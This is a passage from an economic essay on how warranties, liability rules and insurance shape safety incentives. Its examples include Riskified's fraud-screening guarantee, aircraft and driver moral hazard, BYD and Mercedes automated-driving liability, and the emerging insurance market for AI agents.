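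A vendor that never pays out on a warranty saves nothing by improving its product, so payments under these warranties can have done little to make products more reliable. Buyers might still be able to use the warranties to identify better products. Woods (2023), in *Lemons and Liability*, collected about 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect computers. The five sold with a warranty averaged 4.81 out of five stars, and the rest averaged 4.46. That fits the theory that better vendors offer warranties, although customers also rate things like service and can't easily judge how many attacks a product stops. Woods didn't compare products before and after their vendors introduced warranties, so the ratings can't show that any product improved.

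Warranties may have helped in other ways. Woods and Moore think the most useful effect is that vendors have to admit in the small print what their products can't do. Some vendors also require customers to look after their own security, and Rubrik's largest warranty depends on the customer completing health checks and acting on the recommendations. But buyers can't count on a warranty lasting. According to Coalition, four of the six warranties that vendors announced before 2020 seem to have disappeared.

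### Fraud screening that pays for its mistakes

Riskified, an Israeli company, regularly pays out on its guarantee. It uses machine learning to decide which orders online shops should accept. If a customer's bank later reverses a payment because somebody used a stolen card (a chargeback), the shop normally loses the money. Riskified repays the shop if its system approved the order, usually as credit on future bills. In return, it charges a percentage of the value of the orders it approves.

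Riskified's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2025, gives enough figures to follow the cost of these mistakes. The last row divides reimbursements by the value of the orders reviewed:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of orders reviewed | $123.1 billion | $141.2 billion | $155.1 billion |
| Revenue | $297.6 million | $327.5 million | $344.6 million |
| Net cost of reimbursements | $121.8 million | $131.7 million | $143.2 million |
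| Reimbursements per $1,000 reviewed | $0.99 | $0.93 | $0.92 |

Unlike the security vendors, Riskified has a strong reason to reduce mistakes, because it spends about two-fifths of its revenue on its guarantee. Its mistakes per dollar reviewed fell by about 7% in two years, but total mistakes rose by 18% because the value of the orders grew by 26%. Not all of that increase is extra harm, since the shops would have suffered fraud without Riskified too.

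Falling reimbursements don't prove that the system got better at recognising fraud, because it can also cut them by declining more orders. Suppose a shop receives 100,000 orders of $100 each, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and pays a fee of 0.25% on approved orders:

| | Lenient screening | Strict screening |
|---|---|---|
| Orders declined | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Fraudulent orders approved | 200 | 100 |
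| Honest orders declined | 2,200 | 7,100 |
| Vendor's fee | $24,250 | $23,000 |
| Vendor's reimbursements | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Vendor's fee minus reimbursements | $4,250 | $13,000 |

Strict screening halves the vendor's payments and triples what it has left, but the shop loses another $490,000 of honest sales. The fee on approved orders gives the vendor a reason to approve more, but here the fee is far too small. Forter (2022), a rival of Riskified, warned that a vendor with only a chargeback guarantee will decline borderline orders. It claimed shops lose almost $30 to wrongly declined orders for every dollar they lose to fraud. Forter has an interest in making the problem look large, but its reasoning is sound.

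Riskified addresses the problem by also promising a minimum approval rate in its contracts. In the example, a floor of 96% would rule out the strict screening. The company says these minimums are typically higher than the rates shops achieved on their own, but it doesn't include actual approval rates among the key figures it reports each year. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 7% improvement came from better judgement, from declining more orders, or from a change in the mix of shops.

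The best sign of real improvement comes from Riskified's results for 2021. The company said that, for each group of customers that joined at the same time, reimbursements had fallen consistently as a share of billings over three years. Following the same customers removes much of the effect of a changing customer mix, though higher prices or more refusals would also lower the ratio. For the company as a whole, the ratio stayed between 40% and 42% from 2023 to 2025, and Riskified attributed the rise in 2025 mainly to new merchants.

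According to Riskified's *Form 6-K* (2026), the cost of providing its service, most of which is reimbursements, rose by 30% in the second quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while the value of orders grew by 13%. The World Cup may explain part of this, because it brought in many ticket orders, which have historically led to more chargebacks. Over the first half of the year, the cost rose by 15% and the value of orders by 11%.

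The guarantee also helps the vendor learn about its mistakes. A shop that wants its money back has to report the fraud, typically within five days of learning of it, and Riskified uses these reports to train its models. More than 90% of chargebacks arrive within 90 days of the order, so the system gets a steady supply of confirmed mistakes that a vendor without a guarantee might never hear about. Fraud screening is unusually well suited to such guarantees because a bank decides whether a payment stands and the average approved order is worth less than $200. One error can't ruin the vendor, whereas a single large failure of an AI agent might.

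Riskified also sells some screening for a fixed fee without the guarantee. If it published error and approval rates for similar shops under both arrangements, researchers could make a comparison close to the Rolls-Royce one, based on far more failures.

### What the guarantees on AI agents reward

Sellers of AI agents have borrowed from all of these models. Armilla's *AI Warranties Gain Ground* (2025) gives two examples of what a vendor might promise: a certain accuracy on a defined dataset, or a cut in the number of customers a chatbot passes to human staff. Other vendors charge only for cases their agent resolves. The software company Intercom charged 99 cents per resolved conversation when it launched its customer-service agent, Fin, in 2023. Others offer refunds.

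| Guarantee | Measure | What the vendor loses if it fails | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% correct on a defined set of data, in Armilla's example | A sum that the contract sets | Real cases may be harder than the test data |
| Fewer handovers to staff | 20% fewer, in Armilla's example | A sum that the contract sets | The chatbot may make it harder to reach a person |
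| Payment per resolved case | A resolution, as the contract defines it | The fee for that case, such as 99 cents | A customer who gives up may count as satisfied |
| Money back | Whatever the offer specifies | At most the price | Few dissatisfied customers may claim |

Payment per case resembles Power by the Hour, and it removes one bad incentive. A vendor that charges for the amount of text its model processes earns money from a failed attempt and again from the retry, much as an engine maker profits from repairs. If it charges only for resolved cases, it bears the cost of both attempts.

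But the vendor of the refund agent would lose very little from a wrong refund. If it charges the shop 6 cents for each correct refund and nothing for a mistake, halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% would earn it an extra 0.03 cents per refund and save the shop 20 cents. The vendor would gain much more by making the agent handle more cases. If the agent passes half of all requests to staff and the vendor cuts that to 40%, its revenue rises by a fifth. Payment per case therefore rewards the vendor when the agent completes more cases, including ones it should have passed to staff, and barely rewards it for avoiding expensive errors. Rolls-Royce also lost fees when an engine failed, but it had to pay for the repair as well.

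A money-back promise has the same limit. An accuracy guarantee with a large payment could do more, though it could still miss a rare fraud like the forged receipts.

Armilla's article doesn't report any payouts, or failure rates before and after a vendor gave a guarantee. It cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that 90% of AI vendors will rely on insurance-backed performance guarantees by 2028, which is a prediction about sales. If a vendor advertised a rising share of resolved cases, that wouldn't show that its guarantee had made the product more reliable, because AI models have been improving quickly with or without guarantees. Testing that would take a comparison like the one for jet engines, with wrong answers counted as well as resolved cases.

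## Whether people take more risk once they are covered

Rolls-Royce seems to have made its engines last longer under the hourly contract, but the airlines still decided how hard to fly them. A guarantee usually leaves the user some control. It gives the vendor a reason to improve the product but gives the user less reason to look after it, so the failure rate can rise or fall. Economists have studied the effect on users among pilots and drivers. Carmakers have begun promising to pay for crashes that happen during automated parking and driving, which provides a newer case.

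### When both sides can prevent a failure

Helland and Tabarrok set out the theory with a model of warranties that they take from the economists Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross. After a failure the vendor bears a share s of the loss L, and the user bears the remaining 1 − s. Each side adds care until the next bit of it costs as much as it saves that side:

- for the vendor, **s × L × fall in the probability of failure = cost of the extra care**
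- for the user, **(1 − s) × L × fall in the probability of failure = cost of the extra care**

The vendor and the user would take the best level of care for the two together if each counted the whole loss, L. A full guarantee (s = 1) gives the vendor the right incentive and the user none, and a sale "as is" (s = 0) does the opposite. If they split the loss, both take too little care.

Suppose a failure costs $1,000 and happens with probability 0.30 − a − b, where a is the vendor's reduction and b is the user's. Each party pays $5,000 times the square of its own reduction, so each further point costs more than the last. If a guarantee makes the vendor bear a share s of the loss, the vendor chooses a = 0.1 × s and the user chooses b = 0.1 × (1 − s). These always add up to 0.1, so a larger guarantee shifts prevention from the user to the vendor but leaves the failure rate at 20%.

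The result changes once one side can prevent failures more cheaply than the other:

| Who can prevent failures more cheaply | No guarantee | Half the loss guaranteed | Full guarantee | Best care by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| The vendor, at half the cost | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| The user, at half the cost | 10% | 15% | 20% | 0% |

The same full guarantee halves the failure rate in the second row and doubles it in the third.

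Precautions cost money, so a low failure rate isn't the only aim. In the second row, losses and precautions together cost $250 per use without a guarantee and $200 with a full one. The total is lowest, at about $183, when the vendor guarantees two-thirds of the loss, because the user then still takes the cheapest precautions.

The example also assumes that one side's care doesn't affect the value of the other's, but Helland and Tabarrok leave open whether it does. An aircraft maker can make owners' inspections more useful by telling them which parts tend to fail, but giving them many needless warnings may make their efforts less effective.

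The second row shows why users' carelessness is hard to measure. With a full guarantee, the failure rate falls from 20% to 10% even though the user has stopped taking any care. Someone who saw only the failure rate would conclude that the guarantee had not made users less careful. A good test therefore needs a case in which the vendor's care stays fixed while the user's share of the loss changes.

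### Pilots who could no longer sue

A 1994 law that ended lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft after 18 years makes it possible to separate the behavior of owners and pilots from that of makers. A maker chooses a model's safety features at the design stage, and every plane of that model has the same ones. The maker can do very little about a particular plane when it turns 18. The owner, however, loses the right to sue the maker at that point and bears more of the loss from a crash. If accidents change suddenly at 18, and nothing else happens to planes at that age, owners and pilots must have changed what they do.

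In results published in 2012, Helland and Tabarrok found that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% once owners could no longer sue, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, Tabarrok's own summary on Marginal Revolution. In their data, about seven in every 1,000 planes had an accident in a given year, so the fall amounts to roughly one fewer accident per 1,000 planes.

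The 2008 draft puts the fall at about 11% and describes several checks. For most of the fleet, the right to sue ended on one day in 1994, while for younger planes it ended plane by plane over the following years. The estimated fall was almost the same in both groups, at 11.2% and 11.6%. Rerunning the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987 made the fall disappear. Comparing only planes aged 17 and 19 gave a fall of about 15%, but there were too few accidents to rule out chance.

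After losing the right to sue, owners retired older planes and pilots made fewer night flights, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans, which help the authorities know when to start looking for them. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5% and night flying by about two-thirds, according to the draft. Night crashes are nearly twice as likely as daytime ones to kill somebody. The estimated fall in night flying looks too large to take literally, because it comes from a survey that covers only two years after the law and doesn't separate old planes from new ones of the same model.

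Seat belt use and flight plans are harder to study because investigators record them only after a crash, and people who crash may be less careful than those who don't. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at the roughly 10% of accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone. Sudden bad weather can catch both careful and careless pilots, so these crashes should be closer to a random sample. Among them, the share of planes that had passed an inspection in the previous year rose by 14.5%.

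Part of the 13.6% fall comes from planes that stayed on the ground, because the measure counts accidents per plane per year, not per hour flown. If the 5% of planes that owners stopped using had been as accident-prone as the rest, they would account for a little over a third of the fall. They probably account for less, since people tend to give up the planes they fly least. Either way, owners reduced both how much they flew and the risk of each flight, and a guarantee would presumably increase both.

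This account also fits the published article's finding of notable declines in accidents without a mechanical failure, which are the ones a pilot can do most to prevent. The draft found a decline only in minor accidents, so it is less certain that the change saved lives.

Surprisingly, compensation mattered even to people who risked death in a crash whether or not anybody could sue. A shop that lets an AI agent send refunds risks only money, so cover might change its behaviour more. But Helland and Tabarrok warn against generalising, because regulators watch aviation closely and pilots get a lot of safety information. Users who bear more of the loss can't prevent a failure if they don't know how. Many firms that buy AI lack expertise and may be in this position.

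Liability can also affect accidents through prices. Nelson and Drews argue in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (2008) that liability costs cut sales of new small aircraft by 90% and left Americans flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Older planes are probably more dangerous, but lawsuits explain only part of the fall in sales.

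### Drivers who had to insure

Pilots became more careful when they lost protection. American drivers became less careful when states reduced what a careless driver could lose, either by requiring insurance or by adopting no-fault laws. Under no-fault laws, injured people claim mainly from their own insurer and have less right to sue the driver who hit them.

Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers had insurance. They also found that no-fault laws increased deaths by about 6%, though NBER's summary of their work, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, puts the increase at about 10%. The summary suggests that drivers might go faster, wear seat belts less, drink before driving, buy an old car without airbags, or drive more.

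A related study, *On the Road Again*, compared the minimum insurance that states required drivers to carry between 1982 and 2006. Higher minimums were associated with higher death rates, which the study attributes to drivers who had more insurance than they would have chosen.

Most of these studies point the same way, but David Loughran's 2001 study for the research organisation RAND, one of the early ones that Helland and Tabarrok list, found no clear link between no-fault laws and accidents. States also choose their own insurance laws, and a state that changes them may differ in its roads, drinking or policing. These studies had no cutoff like an aircraft's eighteenth birthday, so they are weaker evidence than the pilot study.

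Compulsory insurance made Texas oil producers and Michigan petrol stations more careful, but it seems to have made drivers less careful. Pricing probably explains much of the difference. An insurer can see that a fuel tank is twenty years old and made of bare steel, and charge more for it. The car insurers of the 1980s and 1990s couldn't see how fast a customer drove, so they could raise the premium only after a crash or a conviction. The Texas rule also forced the worst firms out of business, whereas bad drivers with a policy could usually keep driving.

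### Carmakers that pay for their software's crashes

Automated driving moves part of the job of preventing crashes from the driver to the manufacturer, so it also changes who should pay. Engineers grade the systems by level. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when asked, and at Level 4 the car needs no help under certain conditions. The law generally holds the driver responsible at Level 2. Two manufacturers have taken on some of that responsibility at different levels:

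| | BYD, parking (July 2025) | BYD, city driving (May 2026) | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's job | None, according to BYD | Supervise throughout | Take over on request |
| What the maker pays for | Losses in smart parking | All economic losses from crashes where the car is at fault, without a ceiling | Crashes that a system fault causes |
| Main limits | China only | China only, one year, no commercial vehicles, no motorways, "compliant" use | Approved motorways, and a driver who meets the duty of care |

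The Chinese carmaker BYD began by guaranteeing its self-parking system. It said the system had reached the equivalent of Level 4 and that owners could take accident claims to its after-sales staff instead of their insurer, according to The Standard's *BYD makes safety pledge for cars with proprietary assisted driving in China*. BYD's Li Yunfei later said the chairman, Wang Chuanfu, approved the promise because company data put the chance of an accident below one in a million, according to *BYD's Intelligent Parking Accident Probability Less Than One in a Million*. If each accident cost $1,000 to put right, the promise would cost BYD less than a tenth of a cent each time a car parked itself. BYD already considered the system safe when it made the guarantee, so the guarantee may have had little to do with making it safe.

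Drivers used automated parking much more afterwards, although BYD's figures don't agree with one another:

| When BYD's figures appeared | Use before the promise | Use after it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, three weeks after the promise | 30–40% | Over 60% |
| Late May 2026 | – | 86% of parking attempts |
| Around the launch of the city-driving guarantee, 28 May 2026 | 21% | 93% |

The first row comes from KrASIA's *BYD says it will stay the course on assisted and smart driving*, the second from McDee's *BYD claims assisted driving slashes accident rates by over 80%* (2026), and the last from newmobility.news' *BYD pays out if its ADAS systems fail* (2026), which concludes that drivers rely on systems more readily when the manufacturer accepts the consequences.

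That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. BYD sent a major software update to all 21 of its models with assisted driving in the same month as the parking promise. Use of its city-driving function had also grown, from 10% to between 20% and 30%, though that function had no guarantee until the following year. Use on motorways peaked at 90% without a guarantee. Some of the rise in use of the parking function would therefore have happened anyway, as drivers got used to the system and the system improved.

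More use of automated parking could still be good for everyone, because human drivers scrape cars too. BYD says its system causes about one-fiftieth as many scratches and small bumps as people do. If that is right and use rose from 21% to 93%, such damage fell by about 89%. With the smaller rise, from 35% to 60%, it fell by about 37%. This is the best case for a guarantee, where more use reduces total harm because the old method was much worse.

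The calculation depends on BYD's ratio, and drivers may well park the car themselves in the tightest spaces, which would make the system look better than it is. BYD's other figure, that cars using its software have one-sixth as many airbag-triggering crashes per kilometre, calls for even more caution. Drivers use the software most on motorways, where there are no junctions or cyclists. BYD may also attribute a crash to the human driver if they grabbed the wheel a second before it.

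City driving is a harder test because the driver still has to supervise. BYD (2026) promised to pay all economic losses when an owner uses the function "in compliance with regulations" and the car is legally at fault. Wang presented the promise as proof of confidence, which is the signalling argument for warranties. But it also gives drivers who know about it less financial reason to watch the road, because BYD will pay for the repairs, the other car and the injuries, and no insurer will raise their premiums. They still have their own safety to think of, as the pilots did.

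The compliant-use condition is meant to keep the driver attentive, but its effect depends on who applies it. The Chinese insurance outlet 慧保天下 (2026) describes the procedure in *比亚迪免费、无上限兜底智驾高阶功能风险*. The owner reports the crash to the traffic police, BYD and the insurer. BYD's own technicians then decide whether the guarantee applies, and if they refuse, the owner falls back on ordinary insurance. No outside body is involved, and BYD has published no standard for the decision. The outlet notes that a crash can be ambiguous, for example when the software switches itself off just beforehand.

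An owner who has heard that BYD pays for everything could therefore relax, crash, and then learn that relaxing broke the conditions. Vendors that advertise a guarantee broadly and apply it narrowly get the extra use without the cost, while users take less care because they expect protection they don't have. A published standard and an outside judge would remove much of that danger.

The city guarantee has no published record yet. It lasts one year, and BYD hasn't said whether it will then renew the guarantee, charge for it or drop it. At least 12 other Chinese carmakers sell similar cover, often free for the first year, with limits of up to 6 million yuan.

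Mercedes-Benz promised less than many reports suggested. In 2022 Matthew Avery of Thatcham Research, a British insurers' research centre, said that the carmaker would be liable when its Level 3 system was in control. But a company spokesperson told Autovista24 that liability would depend on "the circumstances of each individual case" and that existing law was suitable (*Mercedes-Benz to accept collision liability for autonomous-car technology faults*, 2022). A driver who neglected their duty of care would still be liable, along with the owner.

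Avery also said that the more relaxed drivers become with the system, the longer they may take to regain control when it prompts them to. Buyers pay for the extra time to look at a phone, so a manufacturer can't easily treat doing so as misuse.

Mercedes limited the danger by letting Drive Pilot work only under set conditions on approved motorways. Even after an expansion in Germany, its top speed there was 95 km/h. S&P Global (2026) reports that buyers of such systems paid €6,000 to €7,000, found little use for them, and saw them deactivate regularly. BMW is dropping its equivalent this year, and its head of development said that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with a Level 2 system in the updated S-Class for the American market while it works on a faster version.

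Drive Pilot suggests that accepting responsibility isn't enough to make people use a product. BYD's promises, by contrast, covered a task that drivers wanted done every day. A vendor that must pay for failures may also limit what its product can do, which protects outsiders but disappoints buyers.

### Which side can stop an AI agent's mistakes

Applying Priest's theory of warranties to the AI agent in the worked example means asking whether the vendor or the shop can prevent each kind of failure more cheaply. The vendor is better placed to prevent misread receipts, and the shop is better placed to decide whether the agent may send $10,000. Both can help prevent losses from forged receipts. The vendor can train the agent to recognise forgeries and may notice one gang trying the same trick on several shops, while the shop knows which goods it sold.

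The usual proposal for the shop's side is human review, and vendors' terms already ask for it. Whether it is worth the money depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose a clerk takes one minute to check a refund, at a cost of 30 cents, and a mistake loses the whole refund. The table gives the share of the agent's mistakes the clerk must catch before the check pays for itself:

| Size of refund | Agent wrong 1% of the time | Agent wrong 0.1% of the time |
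|---|---|---|
| $40 | 75% | Never pays |
| $200 | 15% | Never pays |
| $2,000 | 1.5% | 15% |

Checking large refunds is worthwhile even if the clerk misses most mistakes. Checking small ones is worthwhile only if the clerk is very good at catching mistakes and the agent makes them fairly often. A shop can test its clerks by mixing forged receipts in with real ones and counting how many they stop. This matters because a clerk who approves everything costs as much as a careful one.

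As the model predicts, a guarantee reduces what the shop gains from checking refunds. If the vendor covers half of each loss, the clerk must catch twice as many mistakes for the shop to gain from checking, so the shop would stop checking $40 refunds but keep checking $2,000 ones. With a full guarantee, the shop gains nothing from checking refunds of any size.

The right-hand column suggests review matters less as agents improve. If an agent makes one mistake in a thousand refunds, a clerk has to read 999 correct ones for each wrong one, and few people stay alert through that. The vendor then has to do more of the remaining prevention, which strengthens the case for guarantees on small, routine payments. The shop's share stays important for rare, large ones.

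Limiting what the agent may do costs much less than review. The shop in the example handles a million refunds a year at about $40 each, or roughly $110,000 a day. If it had stopped the agent from sending more than $150,000 in a day, the fraudsters could have taken about $80,000 over the weekend instead of $400,000, though some honest customers would have waited until Monday for their money. Nobody has to read receipts to enforce the limit, and the shop can set it in minutes because it knows its normal volume. But if the vendor's guarantee repaid every wrong refund without conditions, the shop would have no financial reason to set a limit.

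## Whether insurers can judge the risk of AI systems

An insurer could give the shop a financial reason to limit its agent by refusing to cover wrong refunds unless the shop sets a daily limit, or by charging more if there isn't one. To do this, the insurer has to know how the shop runs its agent. With that knowledge, it can make a covered firm more careful than an uncovered one, as Michigan's private insurers did with fuel tanks. Otherwise, the insurance mostly removes the firm's fear of loss.

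How much the insurer needs to know depends on how careful the firm would be without insurance. Take again the system that could do $100 million of harm, where $1 million of testing cuts the probability from 2% to 0.5%. Suppose the firm insures the whole loss, and the insurer charges $0.5 million if it believes the firm has done the testing and $2 million if it doesn't. The insurer is sometimes wrong:

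| How often the insurer judges correctly | What testing saves the insured firm |
|---|---|
| 50%, no better than chance | Nothing |
| 60% | $0.3 million |
| 83% | $1 million |
| 100% | $1.5 million |

Without insurance, testing saves $0.3 million for a firm with $20 million in assets and $1.5 million for a firm that could pay for the whole accident. Insurance therefore gives the poorer firm more reason to test if the insurer is right more than 60% of the time, but testing pays for itself only if the insurer is right at least 83% of the time. For the richer firm, insurance weakens the reason to test if the insurer makes any mistakes. Insurance can improve care only if something else, such as limited assets, had already weakened it.

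### Insurers as private regulators

In 2012 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can often regulate behaviour better than governments can. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they wrote that government regulators generally have no information advantage and aren't paid for performance. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, they also stress that insurers keep large databases of past losses and must compete for customers, which gives them a motive to reduce risk.

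Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz disagreed in 2022. They accept that insurers use tools such as deductibles and inspections, but think these mostly limit the carelessness that insurance itself creates. In their view, insurers seldom reduce risk below what it would have been without insurance. They also point out that competition can discourage prevention, because after one insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer that client a cheaper policy.

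In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) credits American insurers with funding safety standards for electrical equipment and crash ratings for cars. He also credits their inspectors and engineers with helping to halve workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after new laws made employers liable. But machines and working practices were changing anyway, so although these cases show that insurers sometimes work on safety, they don't show how much of the improvement insurers caused.

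Trout's 2025 paper cites a better test, which found that safer American drivers tended to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and then became 30% safer. It also cites research which found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on how to avoid lawsuits.

### When insurance reduces harm

Trout's 2025 paper tries to settle the dispute by asking when each side is right. Trout's employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the answer. He finds that two things matter. Firms must be taking too little care to begin with, and insurers must be able and willing to do something about it. The second depends on four conditions:

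| Condition | What helps | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Type of policyholder | A few large firms that can collect information on their own risks | Many consumers or small businesses, each too small to be worth inspecting |
| Type of risk | Large losses and clear rules on who is liable | Criminals who adapt, technology that changes quickly, injuries that appear decades later |
| Type of insurer | A specialist, or a mutual owned by its policyholders | A general insurer with little expertise in the field |
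| Market structure | One dominant insurer, which keeps the benefit of its own safety research | Many rivals that can copy the research |

Clear liability matters because a liability insurer pays only for successful claims, so it can save money by defeating claims as well as by preventing harm. Suppose spending $200,000 on lawyers would cut its expected payments by $500,000, and spending $400,000 on safety would cut them by $600,000. After costs, the lawyers save it $300,000 and the safety work saves $200,000, so it hires the lawyers, even though they don't make anyone safer. Trout thinks strict liability works better with insurance than a fault rule does because it leaves less to argue about.

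Under a fault rule, a dominant insurer has another reason to prefer low standards. Courts tend to judge a firm by what others in its industry do, so an insurer that covers the whole industry could raise its own costs by discovering a better precaution.

Trout concludes that insurance could do the most to reduce harm from catastrophes that hurt outsiders, which the market does least to prevent. An insurer can learn about a new kind of small loss by selling a few cheap policies and seeing what claims arrive. It can't do that with a catastrophe that might bankrupt it, so it has to study the causes in advance or refuse to sell coverage.

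### A narrow mandate for a few developers

Trout expects insurers to refuse, so he wants the government to require cover. He compares two designs:

| | The mandate he rejects | The mandate he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | Only the few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small, frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
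| Exclusions | Many | None for infrastructure failure, weapons of mass destruction or systemic failures of AI agents |
| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including one that the developer owns | Only insurers with a strong financial rating, and no insurer that covers only its parent company |

The last row matters because a company that insures itself through its own subsidiary, called a captive, has no outside inspector. Microsoft and Google already have captives.

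Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects no ordinary insurer to offer much more than $500 million in cover. Beyond that, the developers could form a mutual insurer, or the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly. The nuclear power industry has both a mutual insurer and a joint one.

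At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that pace the higher figure is about 0.5% of its annual revenue. The largest developers could therefore afford the cover, but the price would be an obstacle for Cohere if the law treated it as a frontier developer.

A bigger difficulty is that a $2 billion limit is small compared with the harm from the worst disasters. A $1 billion precaution that cut the probability of $100 billion of harm from 2% to 0.5% would reduce the expected payouts of an insurer with that limit by only $30 million. A joint insurer could still demand the precaution, since the developer would pay for it. A mutual would be less likely to demand it, because the developers that own the mutual would bear the cost.

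Trout prefers a mutual anyway because its members gain from safety research they can share, and because peer pressure worked for nuclear operators. But American utilities mostly sold electricity in separate regions, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and may not want a rival's engineers to examine their models.

### Two decades of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, is the closest precedent for insuring AI. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to make the market grow. The department expected insurers to spread good security habits, much as fire insurers had encouraged sprinklers.

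In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the cyber insurance market grew but did little to improve security. They found that most insurers price a policy by the customer's revenue and industry, because they can't easily judge its security. Insurers send long questionnaires instead of testing the systems. A company can honestly answer that it requires a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, even if it forgot to turn this on for some old accounts.

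Their second article from 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explains why insurers learned so slowly. Companies hid attacks to protect their reputations, and attackers changed their methods. Insurers didn't expect the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Even an insurer's own claims files may not record which safeguards failed, because the lawyers running an investigation sometimes avoid writing that down so that claimants can't obtain it.

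Trout replies in a 2026 article that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require some safeguards, including the second login step. He also argues that crude prices still help, because they rise as a firm does more business and so discourage excessive activity. This works only if insurers measure the right activity. If the shop lets its agent pay suppliers as well as customers, its revenue stays the same, and so does a premium based on revenue.

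Cyber insurance has been profitable, which Trout takes as evidence that insurers price the total risk fairly well. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion of insured losses. American cyber insurers still paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year, below the 40% to 60% that insurers usually aim for. They charged enough, but they could have made the same profit even if their customers had been no safer than anyone else.

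The most useful evidence would be a comparison of break-ins at insured firms and similar uninsured ones, but nobody seems to have published one. Such a comparison would be hard to make because firms that expect attacks have more reason to buy insurance, and insured firms have a reason to report attacks that others might hide. Researchers could instead study the effect of the safeguards that insurers began to require after the ransomware losses. Customers renew their policies at different times of the year, so some had to meet the new conditions months before others. Boomhower used the same kind of difference in timing to study oil producers in Texas.

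Without such a study, the record supports Schwarcz and Wolff's account of the years before 2020. Trout's account of what has changed since is plausible, but he describes what insurers now do without showing how many attacks they have prevented.

### Exclusions spread through ordinary policies

Most firms that use AI haven't bought insurance for it and rely on older policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports AIUC's estimate that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. AIUC has a commercial interest in this estimate because it sells AI-specific insurance, though researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers helped write its report.

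Silent cover is the worst arrangement for safety, because the insurer carries the risk without charging for it or asking about it. Insurers can end it by explicitly covering or excluding AI.

Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes the standard forms that many American insurers use, offered them optional exclusions from January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of the three forms:

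| Form | Losses it excludes if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the definition of generative AI covers any trained machine-learning model that can create content or responses, including text and code, so it would include the refund agent. The forms apply to general liability insurance, which wouldn't normally cover the shop's $400,000 anyway, because the shop lost its own money. But they could matter for the woman with the frozen account if she claimed that the false report to the fraud register had libelled her.

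Many large insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, using these forms or their own wording. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from a Washington think tank, names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax. It reports that more than 60 insurers filed in 2026, and cites a news report that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording is especially broad, since it would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

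Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI may not do so. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. CSIS expects exclusions to become normal at the next round of renewals, and warns that firms will avoid AI they can't insure. Firms could avoid risky uses for this reason, but the prediction is hard to test while most still have silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI.

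### What the specialists sell

A few companies sell insurance written for AI:

| Seller | What it covers | Most it pays one customer |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents that it has audited | $50 million |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations | $25 million |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that falls below an agreed accuracy or exceeds an agreed error rate | Within the $25 million to $50 million that CSIS gives as the ceiling for specialist cover |

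Munich Re's aiSure, offered since 2018, avoids many of the problems of cyber insurance. The insurer and the customer agree on a performance measure, and the insurer can test the model against it before setting a price. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that narrow guarantees like this can work, but they don't think the approach extends to broader safety risks.

Insurers' coverage can also depend on what they can inspect. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber insurance in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, so a firm that uses a service such as ChatGPT isn't eligible. CSIS explains that an insurer can check the data and testing behind a customer's own model, but not behind a rented one, which the customer can't inspect either. Firms with the least control over a model, such as the shop, may therefore also find it hardest to insure.

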